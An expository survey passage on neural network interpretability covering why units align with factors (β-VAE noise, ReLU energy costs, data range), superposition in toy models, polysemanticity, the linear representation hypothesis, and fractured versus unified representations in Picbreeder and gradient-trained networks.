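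Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a linear decoder that has two units and three outputs. In one orientation, c₁ = (4, −3, 5) and c₂ = (1, 1, −1), so the error is 50σ₁² + 3σ₂². If the penalty fixes the product σ₁σ₂ at 1, the minimum error is 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the error is 30.5σ₁² + 22.5σ₂², and its minimum is about 52.4. The decoder can produce the same outputs in both orientations, but the minimum error from noise is more than twice as large after the rotation.

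The best orientation makes c₁ and c₂ perpendicular, which in this example lowers the error slightly further, to about 23.2. The minimum error is twice the product of their lengths. That product is at least the area of the parallelogram they span, and equals it only when they are perpendicular. Rotating the code leaves the area unchanged, so training can reduce the error only by making the directions perpendicular. Principal component analysis (PCA) similarly finds perpendicular directions in order of their variance.

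To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues let the encoder output correlated noise, which makes the objective invariant to rotation again. On dSprites, a data set of simple white shapes, the average disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. This is good evidence that the diagonal noise causes the alignment, although even 0.33 is a low score.

The preferred axes match the factors only if the factors change the picture in roughly perpendicular directions. Size and brightness come close to this for the discs, because enlarging a disc changes pixels at its rim while brightening it mostly changes pixels inside. The effects of identity and expression on a face overlap much more, so a β-VAE may learn a blend of the two. If two factors have perpendicular effects of equal strength, all rotations of the two units are equally good.

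### ReLU units and the cost of activity

In ordinary networks without such noise, the ReLU function is another source of special axes. It replaces negative values with zero in each unit separately, so it does not commute with rotation. Applied to the pair (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the pair becomes (0, −1.41), and ReLU turns it into (0, 0), so no later layer can recover the −1.41.

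This alone does not align units with factors, but it does prevent a unit's output from being negative. As a result, mixing factors takes more energy if activity uses energy. Suppose each disc unit adds the smallest constant that keeps its value from going below zero. Size and brightness have a minimum of −1, so each unit of the aligned code needs a constant of 1. The units of the 20-degree rotation can go as low as −1.28, so they need 1.28. If energy is the average sum of squared activity, the aligned code uses 2.67 and the rotated code 3.95.

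Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, turned this into a theorem. They assume independent factors that range from −a to a with variance σ², and a linear, non-negative code with a fixed total variance C. If M_jk is the weight of factor k in unit j, the lowest possible energy for given weights is

(1 + a²/σ²) C + a² Σ_j Σ_{k≠l} |M_jk| |M_jl|

The first term is the same for all codes. The second is zero only if every unit has at most one non-zero weight, so the lowest-energy codes are modular.

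A related theorem, about data that mix the factors linearly, is false as published because it omits the condition that the code be linear in the factors. A counterexample uses two units for each of the rotated factors u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, and no unit needs an added constant. All four units respond to both s₁ and s₂, but the code uses an energy of 2/3, half that of the best linear code with equally large read-out weights.

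Splitting s₁ and s₂ into positive and negative parts also gives an objective value of 2/3. The two parts of u together contribute u², and u² + v² equals s₁² + s₂² for every rotation. So if there are enough ReLU units to store positive and negative parts separately, the objective is again the same for every rotation.

For nonlinear networks, the evidence is experimental. Whittington and colleagues trained small networks on six independent factors and found that individual units separated the factors only when training combined non-negativity with penalties on both activity and weights. Deep ReLU networks separated the factors in every layer when the inputs were linear mixtures of them, but only in the later layers when the mixtures were nonlinear. Adding a ReLU to a β-VAE also raised its mutual information gap (MIG) scores. Ordinary networks often use ReLU and weight decay but less often penalize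 activity explicitly, which limits how far these results apply to them.

### The range of the factors matters more than their independence

In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that the factors are independent. They derived an exact condition, for any data set, for when the most energy-efficient non-negative linear autoencoder has modular units. The condition depends mostly on whether extreme values of different factors occur together.

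Suppose that discs of extreme size always have medium brightness, and discs of extreme brightness always have medium size, so that |s₁| + |s₂| is never more than 1. The data then fill a diamond instead of a square. Size and brightness are still uncorrelated, and each unit of the aligned code still needs a constant of 1. But the units of the 45-degree rotation never fall below −0.71, so they need a constant of only 0.71, and mixing the two factors now saves energy.

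When the factors are uncorrelated and range from −1 to 1, the best code is modular if the smallest convex shape around the data contains the circle of radius 1. The square contains this circle, but the diamond does not. If we trim all four corners of the square equally, the best code stays modular until the cuts reach the circle, at |s₁| + |s₂| = 1.41. If all four corners are present, the best code is modular even when the factors are strongly dependent. Whether the best code is modular depends only on the outline of the data and the correlations, so a single data point can change the result. In one test, removing one point turned a modular code into a mixed one.

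The exact result is for linear networks, but Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern in nonlinear ones. They trained networks to output the region containing an image's single lit pixel and the pixel's position within that region. Leaving out the corner combinations, such as the lowest region number with the lowest position number, caused strong mixing of region and position within units. An equally strong correlation between the two outputs caused less mixing when the corners were kept. Without the non-negativity and energy constraints, the units mixed region and position even when the two were independent.

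### Assumptions and extra information that identify the factors

Another approach is to give the learner information beyond separate, unlabelled examples. Suppose we know whether each disc comes from a morning or an evening picture. In the morning, size has variance 1.5 and brightness 0.5, and in the evening these are swapped. The units of the aligned code are uncorrelated at both times. Those of the 20-degree rotation have a covariance of −0.32 in the morning and 0.32 in the evening, which cancel if we ignore the time of day. If we use the time of day, we can detect the rotation even if the factors are Gaussian.

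Nonlinear ICA generalises this idea. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) credits Hyvärinen and colleagues with showing in 2019 that an observed auxiliary variable, such as a time segment or a class label, can identify the factors. The factors must be independent given this variable, and the variable must change their distributions enough. Knowing which examples belong together can serve the same purpose. In *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026), recordings are grouped by physical system, and this grouping acts as the auxiliary variable that breaks the rotational symmetry. Related views do not always suffice. LeJEPA also trains on them, but in the idealised Gaussian world of Klindt and colleagues, its best code is determined only up to a rotation.

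Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, showed that the labels can be unnecessary when the factors come from several Gaussian clusters and the decoder is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. The main requirement is that no shift, rotation or other linear change of the factors maps the set of clusters onto itself. A single Gaussian does not meet it because, after suitable rescaling, every rotation about its centre leaves it unchanged. Under some further conditions on the decoder, the data determine both the clusters and the decoder up to a linear change and a shift. If the factors are also independent within each cluster, they are determined up to order, scale and shift. Two clusters are usually enough, whereas the older theorems require more than 2d labelled segments for d Gaussian factors.

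Other recent results rely on how the factors affect the data. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) assume that each factor changes the output in a direction perpendicular to the effects of the others, a property that the β-VAE's noise encourages. If the factors are also independent and at most one is Gaussian, they are identifiable. For dependent factors, Simon and colleagues instead require that every combination of values can occur. Their example is a ball on a rectangular field, whose position can be described by its distances along the two sides or by its distance and angle from the centre. In both descriptions, the two factors move the ball in perpendicular directions, but only the first allows every combination, because the largest possible distance from the centre depends on the angle. As in the results of Dorrell and colleagues,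 the range of the factors matters more than their independence.

In *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026) use sparsity instead. Suppose two parameters of a physical system each affect a different variable. If the code contains their half-sum and half-difference, each variable depends on both units, and the decoder needs four connections instead of two. A penalty on connections therefore favours the unmixed code. The penalty works for a parameter unless another parameter affects every variable that it affects. In the disc pictures, the analogous condition is not met for size, because brightness affects every pixel that size does.

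None of these theorems contradicts the impossibility result of Locatello and colleagues, although Simon and colleagues present theirs as a challenge to it. Each theorem excludes the alternative explanations by making an assumption about the data that usually cannot be checked without knowing the factors. Identifiability also concerns the case in which the data distribution is known exactly, so it does not guarantee that training on a finite sample will find the right code.

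### Rotating the units of a trained network

Experiments can test how special the axes of a real network are. One study found that individual high-level units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of them. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) later tested this in *Network Dissection* on AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise places. They examined the 256 units of its last convolutional layer, each of which responds to a pattern wherever it appears in the image.

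"Network Dissection" marked the regions of each image where a unit was in the top 0.5% of its activity, then compared them with regions that people had labelled with 1,197 visual concepts. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the area that the two sets of regions covered together. The paper measured a layer's interpretability by counting the different concepts its units detected.

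Randomly rotating the representation formed by the 256 units reduced the number of concepts with a detector by 80%. The number fell gradually as the rotation increased. The network still classified images equally well, because the next layer could reverse the rotation. If most directions in the latent space were equally interpretable, the number of concepts with a detector should have stayed about the same.

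So training had aligned concepts with individual units more than with random directions, although the experiment does not show which of the causes above was responsible. Each random direction mixes all 256 units, and some other set of directions, which the experiment did not test, might match the concepts even better than the units do. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the work, reports that human raters found only 194 of the 256 units interpretable. The count of detectors also used only the best-matching concept for each unit, so a unit that responded to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings could still have been counted as a detector for one of them.

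## Why networks store more features than they have units

The rotated disc code had two units for two factors, so rotating the axes back was enough to separate the factors. A layer of a language model may have a few thousand units, but the text it processes can mention far more people, places, programming languages and turns of phrase. Because nearly all of these are absent from any one passage, a network can store more features than it has units. No change of axes can then give every feature its own unit.

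In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated that networks can store more features than they have units. They used networks small enough to inspect completely and trained them on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

### A network that has to compress

In their toy model the input x is simply a list of n features, each of which is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m units, with m smaller than n, and tries to reconstruct it:

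h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, wᵢ, is the direction in latent space that represents feature i. To compute the reconstruction x′ᵢ, the network takes the dot product of h with wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ, and replaces a negative result with zero. Training minimises Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ weights the error on feature i.

The entries of WᵀW are the dot products wᵢ · wⱼ. The diagonal entries determine how strongly each feature affects its own reading. The other entries determine how much one feature affects the reading of another, which Elhage and colleagues call interference.

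One of their experiments had 20 features and five units, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. When all the features were always active, the network kept only the five most important ones, at right angles to each other. As the features became sparser (more often zero), it kept more of them, at first by arranging the less important ones in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Without the ReLU, the network kept only five features at every level of sparsity.

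The smallest case, two features in one unit, shows why the ReLU matters. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works it out for features that are either 0 or 1 and are active independently with probability p. The unit stores the difference h = x₁ − x₂, and the network recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both values are correct unless both features are active, in which case h is 0 and both are recovered as 0, so the average squared error is 2p². Storing only the first feature and always reading the second as 0 gives an error of p. Storing both is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.05 its error is ten times smaller.

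A linear reading of the same unit accounts for only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are, because one active feature is enough to disturb the reading of the other. The ReLU reading fails only when both are active.

Importance determines which features the network packs and which it drops. Suppose errors on the second feature count I times as much as errors on the first. Dropping the second feature then gives a loss of Ip, dropping the first gives p, and packing both gives (1 + I)p². At p = 0.1, the lowest-loss choice is to drop the second feature if I is below 0.11, to pack both if I is between 0.11 and 9, and to drop the first if I is above 9. The best arrangement changes abruptly at each boundary. Elhage and colleagues found similarly abrupt changes, which they call phase changes, when they trained ten networks at each of many combinations of importance and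 sparsity.

How rare features must be for packing to help depends on the model. In this example, packing can help at any p below one half. Shi and colleagues also describe a toy model with a quadratic loss, in which features share dimensions only if their kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variance comes from rare extreme values, exceeds the Gaussian's value of 3. An on-off feature's kurtosis exceeds 3 if the feature is active in fewer than about 21% of inputs or more than about 79%.

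### Five features in two units

When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two units on five equally important features, each active in 5% of inputs, the five directions formed a regular pentagon. Suppose the features are the presence of a table, a lamp, a dog, a boat and a temple in a picture, with directions 72 degrees apart in that order. If each direction has length 1 and the table's lies along the first axis, the units are

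h₁ = table + 0.31 lamp − 0.81 dog − 0.81 boat + 0.31 temple

h₂ = 0.95 lamp + 0.59 dog − 0.59 boat − 0.95 temple

A picture that contains only a table has the code (1, 0). Its dot product is 1 with the table's own direction, cos 72° = 0.31 with the neighbouring directions, lamp and temple, and cos 144° = −0.81 with dog and boat. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a bias of −0.31 removes the interference between neighbours. The table below lists the results for one object and for two kinds of pair, in the order table, lamp, dog, boat, temple.

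| Objects present | Dot products | Output with bias −0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Table and lamp | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Table and dog | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The bias also lowers the correct reading for a lone table from 1 to 0.69. Trained networks compensate by making the directions longer. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, a lone table reads as exactly 1 and everything else as 0, but a feature with a value of 0.5 reads as 0.28, and any value below 0.31 reads as 0.

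No bias can correct the last row. The directions for table and dog add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along the lamp's direction. A faint lamp alone produces the same vector, so no decoder could distinguish the two pictures.

Such errors are rare when the features are rare. If each object appears in 5% of pictures, independently of the others, two or more appear in only 2.3% of pictures. A network that gave table and lamp a unit each and ignored the other objects would miss at least one object in 14% of pictures.

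Some interference is unavoidable. For any d unit vectors in m dimensions, the squared dot products between different vectors add up to at least d(d − m)/m, counting each pair in both orders. For five vectors in a plane, this minimum is 7.5, and the pentagon reaches it exactly. About 6.5 of that total comes from negative dot products, which the ReLU removes whenever only one object is present.

### Why no rotation separates the features

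Rotating the pentagon doesn't change the angles between its five directions. For a unit to respond to only one feature, the other four directions would have to be perpendicular to its axis. In a plane, those four would then lie on a single line, but no two of the pentagon's directions do. At most one direction can therefore be perpendicular to a unit's axis, as the table's is to the axis of h₂, so each unit responds to at least four unrelated objects under every rotation.

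A linear probe does not solve the problem either. A weighted sum of the units recovered each factor exactly in the rotated disc code, but in the pentagon the best weighted sum accounts for only 40% of each feature's variance, if the features are independent and equally variable. A feature can therefore have a poor linear R² even when a nonlinear decoder recovers it accurately.

The toy model's hidden layer has no ReLU, so its axes are arbitrary. To test a case where the axes are not arbitrary, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five hidden units. When the features were dense, units tended to represent one feature each. As sparsity increased, more units represented several features, and some networks contained both kinds of unit.

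Correlations between features affect how a network stores them. In the toy models, features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, where they interfere least. Features that usually occurred together tended to be at right angles, or to point in similar directions if the model had too few dimensions for that. Dining tables and Greek-style buildings seldom appear in the same photograph, so a network can store both in the same units with little interference.

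### How much fits into a larger layer

With 400 features and 30 units, the networks formed several shapes at once, in separate subspaces. Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. The values clustered at 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this tidy geometry is partly a peculiarity of the toy model, and Shi and colleagues report that other losses and correlated data produce different arrangements.

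The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer can grow exponentially with its number of units, m. Two random directions of length 1 in m dimensions typically have a dot product of magnitude about 1/√m, which is 0.016 for 4,096 units.

The tighter limit is on how many features are active at once. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues that a single linear map can read every combination accurately only if the width grows almost with the square of the number of active features. Decoders that search for the sparsest explanation of a code need a width that grows only in proportion to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. In both cases, adding candidate features requires little extra width as long as few are active together.

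Computing new features is harder than storing old ones, and sparse features alone do not guarantee that a network will compute in superposition. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, apparently because the neurons shared the computation. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the set-up had added a linear mixture of the features to the target, and that the advantage vanished without it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the task without this mixture and found that a network trained with squared error computed half the features and ignored the others. Raising the errors to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, produced a shared code in which each feature used five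 to seven neurons.

### Mixed units by accident

Units can also become polysemantic even when a network has enough units to give each feature its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, trace this to the random initial weights. Their earlier post, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in an autoencoder like the toy model, but with at least as many units as features, no biases, and a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations.

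The penalty shrinks all of a feature's weights at the same rate, while the benefit of better reconstruction makes each weight grow in proportion to its size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish until one unit represents the feature, usually the one whose weight was largest at the start. With m units, two given features have a 1/m chance of ending up on the same one. If they do, and their weights have opposite signs, which happens half the time, the ReLU on the output stops them from interfering with each other, so training does not separate them.

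With n features and m units, there are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of polysemantic units is roughly n²/(4m). For 256 features, that is about 64 polysemantic units in a network of 256 units, and still about four in a network of 4,096. Experiments over this range matched the formula fairly well.

However, the training inputs contained only one feature at a time. A commenter on the post objected that two features in one unit cancel when both are active, so training on inputs that contain both would probably separate them. The reply was that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but that the effect of their occurring together more often still needed testing.

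The two accounts differ on what should happen in wider layers. If a shortage of units causes the mixing, it should disappear once there are as many units as features. If accidents cause the mixing, it should decline only in inverse proportion to the number of units, and persist until that number approaches the square of the number of features. The two accounts are hard to compare in a real network because nobody knows how many features it has.

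A more practical test is to change the training while keeping the width fixed. If the units become more specific and the loss does not rise, the network did not need the mixing. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), networks that merely started with negative biases ended with units about as specific as those of the best network trained with an activity penalty, and with a lower loss. The post also suggests testing a single unit by duplicating it, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming ones, and continuing training to see whether each copy comes to represent one feature. Conversely, recovering more features than units from a single layer would show that the mixing is not entirely accidental.

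### The linear representation hypothesis

Superposition presupposes that features correspond to directions. The linear representation hypothesis expresses this as

h(x) ≈ Σⱼ ρⱼ(x) wⱼ

where ρⱼ(x) is the strength of property j in the input x. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, identify two core claims: the code of several concepts together is the sum of their vectors, and the length of each vector reflects the concept's intensity.

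The weak form of the hypothesis is that some concepts have such directions, and the strong form is that all do. Sharkey and colleagues consider the weak form well supported because linear probes can detect many concepts, adding a concept's vector can steer a model's output, and sparse autoencoders find directions that seem interpretable. They report that the strong form is false for some models. Superposition requires only that the weak form hold for the features in question, but describing a network completely as a list of directions requires the strong form.

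Even where the hypothesis holds, the number of features can be ambiguous. Suppose a layer represents coloured shapes by adding one of three colour directions to one of three shape directions. The layer has six features if we count colours and shapes separately, but nine if we count combinations such as "red circle". If it has seven units, it stores more features than it has units only when we count combinations.

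### Evidence from language models

Direct evidence is scarce because the true features of a language model are unknown. Shi and colleagues describe one quantitative test. Squared dot products between random directions in m dimensions average 1/m, so if interference dominates the loss, the loss should fall roughly as 1/m as models become wider. Across open language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91, close to the predicted 1. But the test treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature and examined only the final layer, which converts codes into predictions. The result therefore supports superposition in that layer but provides little evidence about the intermediate layers.

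In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) looked for traces of interference in the connections between features. They trained pairs of toy networks with 100 features and 20 units from different random seeds. Connections needed for the task matched across the two networks, while those due to interference varied independently. Connections from features to output words in a real one-layer language model had shown a similar pattern. This is promising, but Olah and colleagues call their results very preliminary, and a similar pattern does not establish the same cause.

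Some neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts may only be responding to a word those concepts share, such as "bank" for both river banks and banks that lend money. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that shared word forms account for part of the overlap that researchers had attributed to superposition, in models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Labels based on a unit's strongest inputs are also weak evidence of what the unit represents. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the strongest inputs for random directions show coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons.

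Researchers also dispute whether features are independent directions. In the pentagon, interference is always harmful, but Prieto and colleagues, whose 2026 work Shi and colleagues review, found that features that occur together can help reconstruct one another. Their toy models arranged such features in clusters and circles that resemble structures in language models. Some concepts in real models also occupy several dimensions, and some quantities lie along curves. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful.

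Giving networks more neurons seems to help. Kong and colleagues, also covered in the survey by Shi and colleagues, split neurons into several with fewer connections each, keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed. On logical tasks, polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose, especially where neurons had served many features. The gain in accuracy suggests that sharing neurons had hurt performance, but extra neurons also make features less likely to share a neuron by chance. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from a shortage of units, from rotated axes or from accidents of training.

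## When one concept is split across many parts of a network

Rotated axes, superposition and accidents of training all affect how a layer arranges features in its code. A network can also be hard to interpret because of how it computes that code. In the position paper *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025, revised October 2026), Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue that gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to produce networks that handle one concept through several unconnected mechanisms, and unrelated concepts through the same mechanism. They call this a fractured entangled representation. Its opposite, a unified factored representation, computes each regularity once, reuses the result wherever it applies, and keeps unrelated properties separate.

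A picture with a single row of pixels shows the difference. The pixels have positions x from −1 to 1, and there are two bright dots, at −0.5 and 0.5. Let B(u) be a symmetric bump that equals 1 at u = 0 and falls to zero within a distance of 0.2. A unified network could compute the brightness as

B(|x| − a), with a = 0.5

and a fractured one as

B(x − a₁) + B(x + a₂), with a₁ = a₂ = 0.5

Both formulas produce the same picture. The unified network uses one number, a, for both dots' distance from the centre, so raising it to 0.6 moves them apart symmetrically. The fractured network uses a separate number for each dot. These happen to be equal, but raising a₁ to 0.6 moves only the right-hand dot.

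*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fracture as a gap between observation and intervention. Two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still differ under intervention, so test-set accuracy cannot reveal fracture.

### A network that draws one picture

To find such a pair among real networks, Kumar and colleagues used networks that draw pictures. The network receives a pixel's coordinates x and y, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour. Colouring each pixel according to a hidden unit's activation there produces a similar map of that unit. A language model has far too many possible inputs to map in this way.

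One network of each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, and the visitor chose one or more as parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then randomly altered the networks that generated the chosen pictures. It started from very small networks and occasionally added units and connections. Visitors could publish a picture for others to develop further, and nobody set a target. They found thousands of recognisable pictures, including a skull.

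Kumar and colleagues trained the other network by gradient descent to reproduce this skull, starting from random weights and using all 256 by 256 pixels at each of 100,000 steps. Gradient descent had got stuck in all three attempts on the evolved network's irregular connections, so they first converted that network into an ordinary layered one that performs exactly the same computation, adding units that only carry a value forward to a later layer. They gave the gradient-trained network the same layers. Its weights could therefore have taken the evolved network's values, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why training reached a different solution.

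### Activation maps and weight sweeps

The two skulls look identical, but the maps of the hidden units differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Some units correspond to the skull's overall shape and others to its eyes, nose or mouth. The network contains only 24 different maps, and the remaining units repeat them. The gradient-trained network has many more, most of them a patchwork of fine, irregular patterns. According to Kumar and colleagues, it does not seem to encode the skull's two sides as symmetric in any of the 12 layers below the output.

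They then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changes how far the mouth opens. Another makes the skull wink, which breaks the symmetry but leaves the rest of the face intact. In the gradient-trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture in no recognisable way and usually destroys the symmetry. They chose the printed examples to show each network at its best while remaining typical, and the full set is public.

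A butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder gave similar results. One weight in the evolved apple network only swings the stem around the top of the apple. In the gradient-trained version, weights that change the apple's size also change its stem, which is the entanglement the hypothesis describes. Networks with only ReLU units also had disorganised maps. Their units showed skull-like shapes overlaid with fine patterns that cancelled out at the output.

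Kumar and colleagues judged all this by eye, without a numerical score for fracture. The contrast is large enough that a score would probably not reverse it for these three pictures, but without one it is hard to compare other networks or say how fractured a given network is.

### Whether other axes would reveal order

The rotated disc code looked mixed only because its axes were turned, and the same might be true of the gradient-trained skull network. Kumar and colleagues tested this by applying principal component analysis to each layer and mapping the new axes. The maps were slightly more orderly, but still far from those of the evolved network. They acknowledge that principal component analysis gives only one of many possible choices of axes.

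In the two-dot picture, rotating the axes can make a unit's map symmetric without repairing the fracture. Suppose the fractured network has a unit r for the right-hand dot and a unit l for the left-hand one. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the units (r + l)/√2 and (r − l)/√2. The map of (r + l)/√2 is symmetric, but raising a₁ still moves only the right-hand dot. Rotation also preserves the distance between the codes of a pixel and its mirror image, so it can gather a layer's asymmetry into fewer units but cannot remove it. Sweeping the weights is therefore a better test of fracture than looking at the maps.

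Kumar and colleagues also ran sweeps meant to be independent of the axes. They picked a layer and a column of its weight matrix at random and shifted the whole column in a random direction. The evolved network still produced meaningful, symmetric variations, and the gradient-trained one still produced distortions.

This is good evidence that the evolved network's order does not depend on a lucky choice of axes. If all the units in a layer have symmetric maps, every weighted sum of them is symmetric too. The test is weaker evidence that the gradient-trained network has no hidden order. Shifting a single column randomises the axes on only one side of the weight matrix, because each column still belongs to one unit on the other side. A random direction would also usually mix a few orderly directions with many disorderly ones, so the sweeps could miss order confined to a small part of a layer.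 A more direct test would subtract the code of each pixel's mirror image from the pixel's own code, and look for directions in which the difference is always close to zero.

### From a skull to a language model

Kumar and colleagues use the term "representational optimism" for the assumption that better performance must mean better internal representations. The two skull networks are enough to refute it, because they perform equally well on every input but only one is orderly inside. Three pictures are too few to show how often training produces disorderly representations.

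Kumar and colleagues stress that the picture corresponds to a language model's entire behaviour, not to a single answer, because each of its 65,536 pixels is a separate input. But the network trains on all of those pixels and is never tested on others, so it can perform just as well by memorising each half of the skull separately. A language model has to continue text it has never seen, where a mechanism that works only for familiar cases is more likely to fail. The picture network's training data also contain only one skull, with no versions that have a wider mouth or a closed eye, so they don't show which parts should vary together.

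The comparison also changes several things at once. The evolved network started small and grew, people who liked symmetry chose its ancestors, and nobody set out to produce a skull. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley that separates some of these influences. When NEAT was used to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people choosing, the networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent, although a larger network is not necessarily fractured.

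For language models, part of the evidence Kumar and colleagues use is inconsistent answers. GPT-3, an early model, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals in all three. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but failed to replace the words at given positions in a sentence. The March 2025 version of its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

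These failures have other possible explanations. In the sentence test, the model had to change "I" but keep "am". In all three trials it changed both, which kept the grammar correct. A strong preference for grammatical sentences would produce this error even if the model had a single mechanism for finding positions. In the training images, hands with extra thumbs are probably also much rarer on apes than on people.

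Studies of the models' internal workings are more relevant. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It tracked the board partly through rules about particular squares, such as what to update when someone plays A4 and the next two squares in a given direction are occupied. A player would need only one rule for all positions. They also cite an analysis that found Anthropic's Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule of thumb for adding a number near 40 to a number near 50. Several specialised rules for one operation are closer to what the hypothesis predicts, though an approximate rule can also be a useful part of a general method.

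Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition and polysemantic units are probably consequences of fracture. The pentagon of Elhage and colleagues is a counterexample to this as a general claim. Its units are thoroughly polysemantic, but none of its features is fractured, because each has exactly one direction and is read in only one way.

### Transformers that separate five hidden processes

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found that gradient descent produced a much more orderly result. They trained small transformers to predict sequences generated by five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, three of the processes emit one of three symbols and two emit one of four. Every combination of the five symbols has its own token, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens, plus one that marks the start of a sequence. The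 network receives only the token's number, such as 347, with no indication that it stands for five separate symbols.

To predict the next token as well as possible, a network must track what the sequence so far implies about the hidden state of each process. For a process with three states, this takes only two numbers, because the three probabilities add up to 1. Two of the five processes have a more general kind of state, which also takes two numbers to describe. A network could track the five processes separately with 5 × 2 = 10 numbers, or track every combination of states jointly with 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers.

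If the processes are independent, the shorter description loses nothing. For example, if one process is in a given state with probability 0.7 and another is in a given state with probability 0.6, the probability of both is the product, 0.42, so it doesn't need to be stored. Shai and colleagues prove that the shorter description also loses nothing under a weaker condition, that the processes evolve independently once the observed token is known.

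During training, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations fell to about 10. A joint code would need 135. The main model, at 120 units wide, was too narrow to hold the full joint code, but a 480-unit model that could hold it gave similar results. A linear regression on the activations recovered the state of each process accurately, and the five processes occupied subspaces at right angles to each other.

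Shai and colleagues made the task harder by letting each process depend on the symbols emitted by the ones before it. The processes could still be described separately without losing information, and the networks still kept them apart. The researchers then added a dependence that no separate description could capture. The networks first learned the separate code anyway, losing some accuracy, and only gradually added the dimensions needed to correct it. Training used no weight decay, so the preference for a separate code did not come from a penalty on the weights.

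These networks are disentangled in the sense of Higgins and colleagues, with one subspace for each process, though single units may still respond to several processes. The result is weaker evidence against fracture than against entanglement, because two unconnected mechanisms could compute the state of the same process and write it along the same directions without the activations occupying extra dimensions. Both sets of results could hold for the same network, since Shai and colleagues examined the activations, while the weight sweeps of Kumar and colleagues tested the mechanisms that produce them.

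### When to expect one mechanism instead of several

The two experiments also differ greatly in how much a network gains by reusing what it has learned. Each hidden process appears alongside many combinations of the others, so a mechanism that tracks it in one context reduces error in all of them. In the skull picture, a mechanism for the left eye does not help with the right eye unless the network already treats the two sides alike.

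Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning affects whether a network splits a concept. Among the skull image's ancestors, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, well before anything looked like a skull, so later features could build on it. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Calculus requires some arithmetic before the model's general arithmetic is any good, so the model may develop a separate version for calculus. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training networks on the same material in different orders.

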